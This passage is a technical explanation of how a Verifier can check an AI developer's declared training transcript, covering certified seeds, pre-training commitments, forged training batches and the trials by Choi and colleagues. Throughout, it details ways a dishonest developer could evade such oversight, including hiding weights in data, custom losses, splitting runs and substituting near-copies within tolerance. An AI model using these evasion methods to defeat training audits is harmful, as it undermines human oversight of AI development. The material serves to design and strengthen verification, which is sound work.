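Re-running the training cannot expose a false transcript if the declared data produce the recorded weights. The Prover has the best chance of constructing such a transcript if it can choose the starting weights or the data order after training. Choi and colleagues therefore require the Prover to compute both from the dataset.

### What a forger gains from a free choice

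The Prover can declare starting weights so close to the final weights W\* that a little harmless training covers the remaining distance. A Verifier could test whether the declared weights look random, but Choi and colleagues consider such tests too loose to stop this.

The Prover can also design data that push the weights towards the target. In the one-weight model, the example x = 1, y = 21 has a gradient of −40 at w = 1, so it moves the weight to exactly 5. But the Prover has to know the weight at that step, because the same example would move a weight of 1.5 to 5.4.

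Even with fixed data, a forger can choose among many final weights by reordering the examples. Starting at w = 1, training on x = 1, y = 3 and then x = 2, y = 3 gives w = 1.48, while the reverse order gives w = 1.72. With thirteen examples, there are more than six billion possible orders.

### The certified seed

To remove these choices, the Prover hashes every data point, joins the hashes together, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result:

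s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

Here H is a public hash function, d₁ to d_a are the data points, s_rand is the Prover's number, and ∘ means concatenation. The result, s, is the certified seed. Public random-number generators turn it into the starting weights and the order of the data. The Prover holds back the last points in this order as the validation set, so it cannot choose the validation points either.

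A toy dataset shows how this works. It has five examples, A to E, each a single number. The toy hash function squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. The hash of A = 20 is 12, because 400 = 4 · 97 + 12. If the Prover chooses s_rand = 19, joining the five hashes and s_rand gives the number 128975669419, whose hash is 75. This is the seed, and dividing it by 100 gives a starting weight of 0.75.

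To find the order, the Prover writes each example's position after the seed (751 for A, 752 for B and so on), hashes these numbers and sorts the examples by the result. The table also shows that changing A from 20 to 21, a difference of one bit (10100 becomes 10101 in binary), changes the seed to 70.

| Example | Value | Hash | Sorting number if A = 20 | Sorting number if A = 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
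| A | 20 or 21 | 12 or 53 | 43 | 96 |
| B | 34 | 89 | 91 | 44 |
| C | 47 | 75 | 44 | 91 |
| D | 58 | 66 | 96 | 43 |
| E | 71 | 94 | 53 | 94 |

The original order is A, C, E, B, D. After the change it is D, B, C, E, A, so no example keeps its place. The starting weight changes to 0.70, and the Prover now has to hold back A instead of D.

The toy hash function is too simple to be secure. The number 77 also has the hash 12, so the Prover could replace A = 20 with 77 and keep the same seed. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can find such a replacement in practice.

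The Verifier needs only the hashes of the data to recompute the seed. It generates the starting weights, compares them with the first checkpoint, and rejects the transcript if they differ. It also checks statistically that the model trained on the data in the computed order.

This makes designing a batch a circular problem. To steer the weights at step 1,000, the forger must know what they are. They depend on the starting weights and all the earlier batches. Both of those depend on the seed, which depends on the batch the forger is designing. If the forger changes the batch, the starting weights and data order also change, and the forger has to begin again.

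An honest developer that shuffles its data anyway loses little by following this rule. Choi and colleagues allow the generator to make several passes over the data or follow a randomised curriculum. A developer that trains in stages can compute a new seed for each stage, as long as each dataset has too many possible orders for a Prover to search. But data that the model generates during training don't yet exist when the Prover computes the seed.

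### What the 32 free bits allow

Developers have honest reasons to try several seeds. Research summarised in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) found that the starting weights and the data order affect the results of fine-tuning a language model, and that some pretraining seeds produce unusual runs. The free number, which has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values, lets a developer repeat a run with a different seed without altering the data.

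A dishonest Prover would gain little by searching through the 4.3 billion possible seeds. It would have to train the model from each seed to learn what final weights that seed produces, and 4.3 billion training runs are infeasible. It could compare each seed's starting weights with the target weights without any training, but in a model with a trillion weights, the best of 4.3 billion random starts would be at most about 0.0003% closer to the target than an average one.

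In practice, the 32 bits do not limit the number of attempts, because the Prover can also get a new seed by changing a comma in one document. This matters for the statistical check of the order, because each attempt requires no training. A Prover with a false dataset could measure how strongly each checkpoint seems to have memorised each text, then try seeds until an order fits by luck. The best of 4.3 billion attempts would typically have a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each attempt took a thousand operations, the Prover could make 5 × 10²³ attempts with as much computation as the assumed frontier run.

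The Verifier should therefore demand a much smaller p-value than usual, such as 10⁻³⁰. An honest Prover can reach this without difficulty. If 55% of the declared points lie above the median, a sample of about 13,000 points is enough.

### Why another start should not lead to the same weights

Suppose the Prover has a harmless dataset and tries different seeds, hoping that honest training from one of them will end near the forbidden model's weights. Choi and colleagues argue informally that this would take an infeasible number of attempts. Their argument relies on a symmetry among the hidden units, the small computing elements between a network's input and output.

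A network with two hidden units might have the output v₁ · σ(w₁x) + v₂ · σ(w₂x), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swapping the two units' weights only reorders the terms, so the output stays the same. But the list of weights (w₁, w₂, v₁, v₂) changes, for example from (1, 5, 2, 3) to (5, 1, 3, 2). The units in a layer of b units can be arranged in b! ways without changing the output. That is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways for 20 units, and the numbers for separate layers multiply.

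Training preserves these arrangements. If someone exchanges two units before training, each receives the gradients that the other would have received, and the run ends in the same final weights with those two units exchanged. Choi and colleagues write this as

P(R(W₀, Π)) = R(P(W₀), Π)

where R stands for training on the data sequence Π, and P for a rearrangement of the hidden units. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the same property, which holds for common update rules. It fails if the developer gives particular units their own learning rates, or switches off a fixed selection of units at each step (dropout), which developers of language models rarely do now.

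The random generator treats all units in a layer alike, so it is equally likely to produce a given start or any rearrangement of it. All rearrangements of a given end point are therefore equally likely too. Suppose that K of them lie more than 2r apart from each other. If the target A is within r of one of these points, B, then its distance from any other, C, is

‖A − C‖ ≥ ‖C − B‖ − ‖A − B‖ > 2r − r = r

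so the target can be close to only one of the K points. A random start then has a chance of at most 1 in K of ending within r of the target. With 20 hidden units and all arrangements far apart, trying all 4.3 billion values of the free number would succeed with a probability of about two in a billion. Large models have thousands of units in each layer.

The distance r has to be at least as large as the Verifier's tolerance for reproduction error, so a loose tolerance weakens this argument as well. The argument assumes, without proof, that the number of arrangements at least r apart grows faster than any fixed power of the number of weights. Some arrangements are certainly close together, because swapping two units out of thousands moves very few weights. Choi and colleagues leave open which conditions would guarantee enough distant arrangements, though one can estimate the distances for a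 particular model by rearranging its weights.

The assumption is false for some models. In the one-weight model, repeated training on x = 1, y = 3 moves the weight towards 3 from any start, and so does training on x = 2, y = 6. A Prover could therefore train on one example and declare the other, whatever the seed. The same is true of larger linear models with enough data. Choi and colleagues also describe a two-layer network whose training labels are all zero. Its weights always end at zero, so there is no distance between its arrangements.

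Large language models do not seem to behave like this. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the hidden units of two models line up more closely than they would if the models had started from independent random weights. Among 21 open models, they recognised all 69 related pairs. One pair included a model trained on another 750 billion tokens after it branched off from Meta's Llama 2, so the arrangement of the units survives a great deal of further training.

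Other traces of the starting weights survive training. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave random text to an untrained language model with 1.2 billion weights. With one seed, the model predicted the same token, out of a vocabulary of roughly 50,000, for about 10% of the longest sequences. With another seed, it predicted a different token most often. Li and colleagues found that such preferences persist through training and can be used to distinguish models that differ only in their starting weights. This might give a Verifier another way to check a declared seed.

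*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with different starting weights or data orders came to behave more alike over a trillion tokens of training. This is compatible with the argument, because two models can behave alike while their weights are far apart. If the Prover trained a new model from a random start to imitate the forbidden one, its hidden units would probably still be arranged differently.

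### Committing before training

The Prover can compute the certified seed at any time, and the seed does not fix settings such as the learning rate. If the seed were the only safeguard, the Prover could finish a forbidden run and then spend months looking for a permitted dataset and settings that lead to the same weights.

Shavit would have the chip's firmware log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. The hash proves that the Prover committed to the data and settings before it knew what weights the run would produce or when the chip would record them, so it had no recorded weights to fit a false transcript to. The Prover also cannot change the declared learning rate afterwards to explain a checkpoint that doesn't fit.

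A Prover that has already trained the forbidden model on exempt chips knows the target weights before it commits. But it still needs a permitted dataset that produces those weights when training begins from the certified starting weights and follows the certified data order. The rules must also limit how many commitments the Prover can make. Otherwise it could log a million hashes and later reveal only the transcript that fits best.

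According to *SciCheck*, a verification system cannot require developers to fix the training procedure in advance, because finding a good procedure is itself part of the research. This objection is strong for small experiments but weaker for a frontier run, where mistakes are so expensive that a developer has good reason to test its settings on smaller models first. If the developer has to change something midway, it could log an amended commitment before continuing, when it would know the current weights but not the later ones.

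Schemes for outsourced training already use commitments of this kind. In *OVIG* (2026), the customer publishes the starting model, the data and the training rules, so the company doing the training cannot choose them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system that publishes hashes of the dataset, starting weights and settings, along with a public seed for sampling the data.

Under a treaty, the Prover sets its own task, but the Verifier could still contribute to the seed. Baker and colleagues suggest making a run's results depend on a value that the Verifier supplies, which proves that the Prover produced the results after receiving the value. If the seed included a random number that the Verifier supplied only after the Prover had committed to its dataset, the Prover could no longer search for a convenient seed in advance. Liu and Sharma also give each run a single-use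 number and count an aborted run as a failure, so a Prover cannot keep restarting until the random checks miss its cheating.

### Reporting one run as several

Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10²⁵ operations, and the Prover reports a run of 5 × 10²⁵ as five runs, each starting from the previous run's final weights. All five would pass a re-run, because the Prover did carry out the computation in each one.

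Shavit's rule that starting weights must come from a known generator and a short seed prevents this. A 256-bit seed allows at most 2²⁵⁶ different starts, whereas a trillion 16-bit weights have 2 to the power of 16 trillion possible values. It is practically impossible, then, for trained weights to have a short seed, so the second of the five runs fails as soon as the Verifier generates its declared start. If the seed could be as long as the weights, the Prover could submit the trained weights as the seed.

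A Prover that honestly fine-tuned an earlier model must declare that model, and the Verifier must add up the computation for the whole chain of training runs.

A Prover might try to hide the connection between two models by inventing random starting weights and an early history for the later one. The Verifier could use the test of Zhu and colleagues to check whether the models are related. The Prover can defeat the basic version of the test by rearranging the hidden units after training. A second version matches up the units before comparing them and still separated related models from 141 unrelated pairs, though its p-values are not exact.

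### What these rules leave open

Choi and colleagues treat the hash function as a random oracle, an imaginary function that gives an independent random answer to every new input. No real program can do this, and they leave finding a more realistic assumption to others. A hash function could make it infeasible to find two files with the same hash and still give similar hashes to similar files, which would help a forger. Cryptographers often treat hash functions as random oracles, and doing so seems less risky than relying on the unproved assumption about hidden units.

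The circular problem would also disappear if a forger could design data that steer a model the same way whatever its current weights. This is easy in the one-weight model. The example x = 1, y = 1,000 has a gradient of −1,998 at w = 1 and −1,996 at w = 2, so it moves the weight by almost the same amount from either point. Choi and colleagues know of no way to do this for a real network, where the gradient depends on all the other weights. Baker and colleagues suggest that the Verifier look for such data anyway, by checking whether most gradients in a sample are suspiciously alike.

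The declared code is a more immediate concern. A Prover could hide precomputed weights in its "training data" and submit a program that copies them into the model instead of learning from them. A re-run would reproduce every checkpoint exactly. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require the code to have the form

W_{i+1} = W_i + u(g₁, …, g_i), with g_i = ∇L(f(X_i; W_i))

where f is the model, X_i is a batch and u is a simple update rule, for instance one that fits into 10,000 characters of code. The Verifier runs each part separately and computes the gradients with its own software, so the program cannot overwrite the weights directly. Liu and Sharma likewise limit the length of the update program, so that the information in the model has to come from the data.

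The Prover can still cheat with code of this form if it can choose any loss function. With the loss (w − 5)², ordinary gradient descent takes the weight w to 5 from any certified starting value and with any data order. For a large model, the target weights would not fit in a short program, so the Prover would have to hide them in the dataset. The Verifier therefore has to check that the loss measures only the model's predictions, and examine the data for hidden weights.

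## Whether different data can lead to the same weights

The rules on seeds, code and commitments fix where a training run starts and the order in which it uses the data. They don't rule out a second dataset that would lead to the same weights under the same rules, and for a large model such a dataset almost certainly exists. It is harder to determine whether a Prover could find one, and researchers have studied this mainly for single training steps.

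### Counting datasets and models

Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion 16-bit weights on ten trillion tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so the whole dataset carries 1.66 × 10¹⁴ bits, and there are 2 to the power of 1.66 × 10¹⁴ possible datasets of this size. The finished model has 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, so there are at most 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ possible models.

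If the settings are fixed and training is exactly reproducible, each dataset leads to one set of final weights. There are far more possible datasets than possible sets of weights, so nearly every dataset must lead to the same weights as some other dataset. There can be at most one exception for each set of weights, so the exceptions are a tiny fraction of all datasets.

The certified seed does not change this. It gives each dataset its own starting weights and data order, but the finished model still has only 1.6 × 10¹³ bits.

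Most possible datasets are random strings of tokens that an inspector would reject at a glance, but the argument also works for readable text. If a good language model can compress ordinary text to roughly three bits per token, there are about 2 to the power of 3 × 10¹³ plausible datasets, still far more than the number of possible models.

A second dataset that leads to the same weights does no harm as long as nobody can find it, and the same is true of a second file that shares a hash with the first.

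The balance changes if the transcript also has to match weights that the chips recorded during training.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Dataset of ten trillion tokens | 1.66 × 10¹⁴ |
| Final weights | 1.6 × 10¹³ |
| Eleven full checkpoints | 1.76 × 10¹⁴ |
| One weight shard, if 64 chips share the model | 2.5 × 10¹¹ |
| One batch of ten million tokens | 1.66 × 10⁸ |

Eleven checkpoints, spread evenly over the run, contain more bits than the data. This makes the number of possible checkpoint sequences larger than the number of possible datasets, so two datasets no longer have to share a sequence. If training assigned datasets to sequences at random, the chance that any other dataset fitted all eleven checkpoints would be about 1 in 2 to the power of ten trillion. This estimate is rough because similar datasets lead to similar weights. The Verifier's tolerance for reproduction error also reduces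 the number of bits that matter. If only half the bits of each weight mattered, 21 checkpoints would be needed to exceed the number of bits in the data.

A single logged shard constrains the data far less, because it has only about 1/660 as many bits as the dataset. But the frontier run assumed earlier would log about 6,400 shards a day for 90 days, and together these would have nearly 900 times as many bits as the dataset.

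The weights have about 100,000 times as many bits as the batch used in a single training step. There are therefore far more possible weights than possible batches, so counting them gives no reason to expect that two different batches would turn the same weights into the same new weights. Most of the research concerns this case, where the Prover keeps all the recorded weights and replaces only the data used between them.

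### Replacing a batch within a tolerance

This research began with machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, for example because a person has withdrawn consent under European privacy law. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that data. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked whether a developer could use a proof-of-learning log to prove that it had retrained. A dishonest developer would keep the old model and edit the withdrawn data out of the log. Like Shavit's Prover, this developer has the whole true log to work from.

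In their definition, a log is valid if every step leads to the next recorded weights within a tolerance ε:

‖w_{i+1} − g(w_i, x_i)‖ ≤ ε

Here w_i are the recorded weights, x_i is the batch and g is the update rule. A dataset D′ forges a dataset D if, for every exact log of training on D, someone could keep all the weights, replace every batch with one from D′ and still have a valid log. If D also forges D′, the two datasets are forgeable. *zkUnlearner* (2025), which describes a cryptographic system for proving unlearning, calls a replacement with ε = 0 an exact forgery and one with a small positive ε an approximate forgery.

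Thudi and colleagues proved that approximate forgeries exist if the batches are large enough. Their theorem applies to update rules that average over the examples in a batch, as ordinary gradient descent does, and to two datasets drawn independently at random from the same distribution. For given weights, let μ be the average update over this distribution and σ the typical distance between one example's update and μ. In a batch of b examples the random differences partly cancel, so the probability that the batch's update lies at least ε from μ is at most

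σ² / (b · ε²)

If two batches both lie within ε of μ, they lie within 2ε of each other. As b grows, the probability that both lie within ε of μ approaches 1 at every step of the run. For large enough b, each dataset can therefore almost surely be used to forge the other, however small the tolerance.

The theorem requires very large batches, though. Suppose the updates from single examples typically lie 0.01 from the average, and the forger wants the updates from both batches to lie within 10⁻⁶ of it. The bound helps the forger only if each batch contains more than 100 million examples. A batch of ten million tokens contains only about 2,400 sequences of 4,096 tokens, and its update would typically still lie 0.0002 from the average.

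The other assumptions also favour the forger. To guarantee a disjoint replacement dataset, Thudi and colleagues let the developer choose the batch size and draw new examples without limit, and they assume that no example repeats. But Suliman and colleagues note that there are only finitely many digital images of a given size. The same is true of texts of a given length. Even with these assumptions, the result concerns an enlarged version of the original dataset.

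The most important assumption for a Verifier is that both datasets come from the same distribution. If 10% of a Prover's training data were code, about 10% of the replacement data in this theorem would be code too. The theorem makes it plausible that a Prover could hide that it used one document instead of another of the same kind, but it gives no reason to think that a Prover could train on exploit code and claim to have trained on novels.

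A valid log that omits a data point might come from a developer that never used the point, or from one that used it and then forged the log. Thudi and colleagues therefore conclude that neither the final weights nor the sequence of checkpoints can prove that a data point was not used, and that an auditor has to check the training process itself. They suggest cryptographic proofs of computation but concede that these alone are not enough, because a developer could train in secret and then produce a correct proof for the forged batches. So they would also restrict where the data may come from.

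This conclusion depends on a positive tolerance. Thudi and colleagues assume that rounding noise prevents a Verifier from demanding an exact match (ε = 0). That was reasonable in 2021, but later work, including that of Srivastava and colleagues, has shown that different chips can reproduce a training run exactly, at least for small models.

Thudi and colleagues also tried to forge real training steps. They trained a small network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, picked steps that had used a certain image, and looked for replacement batches among the other images. With batches of 1,000 images, the resulting weights differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. When only 1,000 images were available as replacements, the error was still below 10⁻⁴. Larger batches reduced the error by several orders of magnitude, as the theorem predicts, while having more images to choose from helped only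 slightly. Thudi and colleagues call forging practical because these errors are far below 1, but the Verifier will compare them with the reproduction error, which can be much smaller.

### Steps that have no exact replacement

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) reached nearly the opposite result with the same kind of model. They looked for steps at which no other batch leads to exactly the same weights. In their version of the problem, the forger knows the dataset, all the recorded weights and the order of the data. The forger succeeds by finding a different batch from the same dataset that gives the same next weights to the last digit.

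At a given step, each example in the dataset has a fixed gradient. If two different batches of the same size lead to the same weights, their gradients have the same total. Subtracting one total from the other cancels any example that is in both batches and leaves a group of gradients, some added and some subtracted, that sum to zero. If the dataset contains no such group, no two different batches of the same size from it can lead to the same weights.

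Testing every possible group would take far too long, so Baluta and colleagues look only at whether each number is odd or even. Suppose a model has three weights and the computer stores each gradient as whole multiples of some smallest unit:

| Example | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 7 |

Only A has an odd number in the first column, so any group that contains A, with either sign, has an odd total there, which cannot be zero. In the same way, the second column rules out a total of zero for every group with B, and the third for every group with C. Therefore, no two different batches from these three examples can have the same total.

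For a real model, a program records whether each example's number for each weight is odd or even. It then checks whether any group of examples has an even total for every weight. If no group does, the step is unforgeable. Otherwise the test is inconclusive, because an even total need not be zero. The test can succeed only if the model has at least as many weights as there are examples.

Baluta's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Security Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), gives the results for three image models. Each test covered at least 25,600 training examples, with gradients stored to 26 binary places.

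| Model | Weights | Checkpoints tested | Proved unforgeable | Average time per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet5 | 61,706 | 25 | 25 | 23 seconds |
| ResNet-mini | 1.5 million | 25 | 25 | 21.5 minutes |
| VGG-mini | 5.7 million | 5 | 5 | 2.7 hours |

Baluta's results differ from those of Thudi and colleagues mostly because of precision. Baluta also repeated the test on five LeNet5 checkpoints with fewer binary places. With 13 or fewer (differences of about 10⁻⁴), the test was inconclusive for all five. With 21 or more (differences of less than 10⁻⁶), it ruled out exact replacements for all five. The two sets of results are compatible because the forgeries of Thudi and colleagues were only close replacements, with errors of roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶, while Baluta's test ruled out exact replacements from the same dataset.

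Baluta argued that a Verifier must accept no error at all, because small errors grow. In one experiment, she added the same gradients in two different orders, which changed the result by less than 10⁻¹³. After one more pass through the data, some weights in the two versions differed by 0.0003 to 0.002.

This growth is of limited use to a Verifier, who starts each segment from the Prover's declared checkpoint, so errors from earlier segments do not carry over into the re-run. Errors within a segment have little time to grow, especially in larger models. In VGG-mini, the effect of a forged step first shrank and took about 8,000 further steps to exceed its original size. Rounding errors in honest training grow in the same way, so using a longer segment does not distinguish them from forgeries. The argument for exact matches is strong only if the Prover and the Verifier can first remove the rounding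 noise.

The proofs also assume fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, so that the order of additions doesn't affect the total. With ordinary floating-point numbers, Baluta added up one batch in 1,000 random orders and got 1,000 different totals.

A larger limitation is that Baluta's test covers only replacements from the dataset the Prover released. It does not rule out forgery by a Prover that invents new examples, or by one that chose its data and settings before training with a forgery in mind. It also covers only replacements that keep all the recorded weights. A different sequence of weights could still end in the same model. If only the final weights have to match, the counting argument shows that such a sequence must exist for a very large dataset.

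The test would also be hard to apply to a frontier model because of the computation required. Ten trillion tokens make about 2.4 billion sequences, so a model with a trillion weights has enough weights for the test. But the computation grows with the number of weights times the square of the number of sequences. For a single checkpoint, this comes to about 6 × 10³⁰ operations, more than 10,000 times as many as in the assumed frontier run. Testing only the 1.1 million sequences from one hour of that run would take about 0.2% of the run's computation, but would rule out only replacements from the same hour.

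### Forging errors and rounding noise

If the Verifier has to allow some tolerance, the forger's error must be small enough to pass as noise. Suliman and colleagues measured the forger's error and the noise on the same models, and found that the comparison depends strongly on how much of a batch the forger has to replace.

When the forger replaced every example in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest reproduction error in the 32-bit format and in float16, one of the two common 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, the other, it was about 100 times as large. A Verifier that had measured the reproduction error on the right hardware would have caught all of these forgeries.

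Replacing one example was much easier, since the rest of the batch stayed the same. The error was then between about ten and nearly 100,000 times the reproduction error. In bfloat16, with batches of 100, the best forgeries had errors about as large as the noise or ten times as large. A tolerance wide enough to allow for unfamiliar hardware could let these forgeries through.

Much of this variation came from how well the model already predicted the example. An example with a low loss has a small gradient, so the forger can replace it with another example whose gradient is also small. Suliman and colleagues found that good substitutes were much harder to find early in training, when most losses are high.

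This somewhat favours the Verifier, because the examples that changed the model most are also the hardest to disguise. But the difficulty also depends on how often training used the example, because the same replacement has to work at every step that used it. Image models usually train on the same data many times, so the replacement has to work many times, including early in training. A language model may train on a text only once, and then the forger has to replace it at just one step.

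### Replacements from outside the dataset

The forgers in these experiments searched only among existing training examples. Suliman and colleagues also studied whether invented examples could match a gradient exactly.

For a batch with a single example, they proved that two different examples never give the same gradient in a fully connected network that sorts inputs into classes. Different examples can give the same gradient in the one-weight model from earlier sections, where x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 3 both give −4. But that model has no bias, which is a weight added to the output whatever the input. If we add a bias that starts at zero, its gradient is −4 for the first example and −2 for the second, so the two updates no longer match.

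Larger batches give the forger more freedom, because only the total has to match. Let d be the number of values in each input, b the batch size and d₁ the number of units in the first hidden layer. Suliman and colleagues proved that infinitely many other batches have exactly the same gradient if

d · b > d₁ · (d + b)

For 32 images of 784 pixels each and a layer of 8 units, the left side is 25,088 and the right side is 6,528, so exact replacements exist. With 100 units, the right side is 81,600 and the condition fails. It never holds when the first hidden layer has at least as many units as the input has values. Exact replacements might still exist in such a network, but this theorem does not prove it.

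The theorem also allows the replacements to contain any real numbers, but pixel values in an image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the Verifier would reject anything else. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find a replacement with valid pixel values, and they conjecture that finding one may be computationally infeasible even for simple linear models. Finding a valid replacement is probably at least as hard for text, because a forger can't change a token slightly, only exchange it for another.

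Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how much of the space of possible data would serve a forger. In the one-weight model at w = 1, an example has the gradient −4 if

y = x + 2/x

The examples (x, y) = (1, 3), (2, 3) and (4, 4.5) all satisfy this equation. All the exact replacements lie on a curve, which has no area. If the Verifier allows a tolerance ε, the curve widens into a thin strip.

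Dixit and colleagues proved similar results for linear regression with many inputs and for networks with one hidden layer. If each example has d inputs, the share of the space that the replacements occupy is at most proportional to ε, and to ε^d once ε is small. With 100 inputs, a tolerance ten times smaller then reduces the upper limit by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. For more general models, they proved under some smoothness conditions that the volume is at most proportional to

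ε^((d − r)/2)

where r is roughly the number of directions in which a change in the data hardly affects the gradient. The more such directions a model has, the weaker this limit becomes.

These results are compatible with the theorem of Thudi and colleagues, which guarantees that random batches will match within a fixed tolerance if the batches are large enough. Dixit and colleagues instead keep the batch size fixed and shrink the tolerance. This is closer to a Verifier's situation, because a Verifier can set the tolerance. The effect of batch size is another reason for the agreed rules to limit it.

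A small set of replacements can still be easy to find if the forger knows how to calculate them. Anyone can solve the equation for the one-weight model, and Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that a forger can construct replacements that random sampling would never produce. They argue that such data would look unusual and that statistical tests could detect it. This is plausible for invented numbers, but a lightly edited copy of a real example may have nearly the same gradient as the original and would look normal.

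The results also do not transfer directly to text, because they measure volume in a continuous space, where the set of all possible texts has zero volume. A matching set with a tiny volume could in principle still contain many texts, so for a language model one would have to count the matching texts instead.

### From small models to frontier training runs

The largest model in these forging experiments had 5.7 million weights, and the only language model had about 658,000. With a trillion weights, the forger would have far more values to match, which should make it harder to replace whole batches. But if a batch contains 2,400 sequences, each sequence has little effect on the update, and low-precision numbers add more noise. Replacing a single text may therefore be easier than in the experiments. Baluta trained her models with 64-bit numbers, so her results do not show how often her test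 would succeed with the 16-bit and 8-bit formats that large developers use.

Near-copies will probably always be a problem. Thudi and colleagues proved that if the update changes smoothly with the data, a sufficiently similar example will pass at any positive tolerance. A Prover might thus declare a document with one comma changed. If every document had such a change, the transcript would count as completely different from the true one by Shavit's measure, even though no regulator would care about the commas. A claim of uniqueness should therefore treat near-copies as the same data, except where a small change matters, as it might in exploit code.

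The simplest way to use any of these forgeries is to keep the starting weights and replace the data. The certified seed blocks this because different data require different starting weights. Thudi and colleagues did not restrict the order of the data and left such rules to later work.

To get around the seed, the Prover would have to choose the false dataset first, start from the weights that dataset's seed prescribes, and then train on forbidden data that imitate each of the false dataset's batches. The Prover would gain little from this if the Verifier demands exact matches, because the forbidden data can only produce the model that the false dataset would have produced anyway. If the Verifier allows some tolerance, the forbidden data can shift the weights slightly in every segment. The assumed frontier run has more than 2,000 hourly segments, so these small deviations could add up to a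 different model. The size of the tolerance therefore matters more than whether exact replacements exist.

A Prover could also look for an entirely different history, with other checkpoints, that ends in the same weights. Suliman and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can construct one from ordinary training steps. They report that earlier attempts relied on steps with almost no gradient, and that reordering the data was unlikely to produce given weights. The counting argument shows that such histories exist if only the final weights have to match, but not how to find them.

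Even if the Prover found an exact match that followed all the rules, the harm would depend on the purpose of the data restriction. The model would be identical to one that an honest developer could have trained on the declared data. If a treaty restricts data to limit what models can do, the false history might make little difference, provided the Prover had not designed the declared data to produce a dangerous model. If a person had withdrawn consent to the use of their private records, the false history would still conceal a violation.

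## What the combined checks caught and missed

Choi and colleagues combined the certified seed, the memorisation tests and re-running into one protocol. They also made several kinds of false transcript to see which tests would detect them.

### The protocol in order

The Prover hands over the data, the settings, the checkpoints and the final model. The Verifier then works through six steps:

1. It checks that the last checkpoint is the final model.
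2. It computes the certified seed and, from it, the data order and the validation set.
3. It rejects the transcript if the starting weights do not match the seed.
4. It tests every segment and lists the suspicious ones. It runs the order test and calculates λ, the upper bound on skipped data. It also checks that the loss on the validation set changes smoothly between checkpoints, and that the weights moved about as far as in neighbouring segments.
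5. It adds some randomly chosen segments to the list.
6. It re-runs every segment on the list and compares the resulting weights with the Prover's.

A sudden change in validation loss or an unusually large movement of the weights suggests that a checkpoint came from somewhere else, or that the segment contained more training than the Prover declared. Neither is proof, so the Verifier re-runs the segment to check. The random segments in step 5 are meant to catch a Prover that cheated in every segment. If every segment contained extra data, the weights would move too far in all of them, and none would stand out from its neighbours.

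Choi and colleagues do not say how large an irregularity must be to put a segment on the list, or how many random segments to add. They also report only the results of individual tests, not final verdicts from the complete protocol, so nobody knows how often the protocol would reject an honest Prover or accept a dishonest one.

### What the checks cost

For each segment, the Verifier samples 1% as many data points as the segment contains and needs four sets of losses:

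- the segment's declared data at the new checkpoint
- the same data at the previous checkpoint
- validation data at the new checkpoint
- random training data from the whole run at the new checkpoint

It already has the validation losses for the previous checkpoint from the segment before. Since a loss takes about a third as much computation as a training step on the same data, the total is

4 × 0.01 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3% of the training computation.

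This count assumes that the Verifier uses the same random training data at every checkpoint. The order test compares jumps, which require two losses per data point, so a fresh sample for each segment would raise the total to about 1.7%. Hashing the data adds little to the total.

Re-running segments adds to this and can easily take more computation than everything else. The GPT-2 run that Choi and colleagues used had 18 segments, so re-running one took 5.6% of the training computation. The frontier run assumed earlier has 2,160 hourly segments, so the 1.3% would be enough for about 29 re-runs. If the Verifier reduced its sample to 0.1%, it could use nine tenths of that computation for re-runs instead.

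A Verifier may also lack the right hardware to re-run a segment. Choi and colleagues suggest that it could ask the Prover to repeat the segment on the Prover's own chips and save checkpoints more often. The Verifier would then apply the whole protocol to the shorter segments between those checkpoints, and repeat this until the segments were short enough for it to re-run one itself.

### Two runs joined together

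In one trial, the first nine checkpoints came from one GPT-2 run and the rest from another. A Prover could use such a transcript to hide what the second model learned before the join.

The weights moved much further at the join than in any ordinary segment, so the Verifier would have put that segment on its list. The memorisation scores also revealed the join, because later checkpoints showed no trace of the data from before it. In an honest run, a checkpoint still shows traces of several earlier segments. The Verifier has to test old data at later checkpoints to see this, which Choi and colleagues treat as optional and do not include in the 1.3%.

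### Invented checkpoints

In another trial, Choi and colleagues trained the model honestly up to the fifth checkpoint, then calculated the remaining checkpoints as blends of that one and a final one, without any training in between. This avoids a single large jump in the weights, and they could choose the blends so that the validation loss looked normal too.

With a 1% sample, the memorisation test exposed the invented checkpoints because they lacked the usual peak for the most recent data. Choi and colleagues got the same result with the 1-billion-weight Pythia model after inventing the checkpoints between the 67th and 80th.

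### Undeclared data

Choi and colleagues next added data to only the first, tenth or last segment. They added either 50% more text from the same collection of web pages or 5% more data in the form of code from GitHub. They repeated each trial with four random seeds.

The memorisation test, again with a 1% sample, showed no difference between these segments and honest ones, but the weight changes spiked at the altered segment. When Choi and colleagues re-ran the segment with only the declared data, the result was further from the reported checkpoint than repeated honest runs were from each other.

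The researchers repeated the trial on the Pythia model with 70 million weights, adding about 3% more data from the same source to the first, middle or last segment. As before, re-running the training exposed the addition. They mention a suspicious spike in the weight changes only for the middle segment, so the record of weight changes seems less dependable than re-running when the addition is small.

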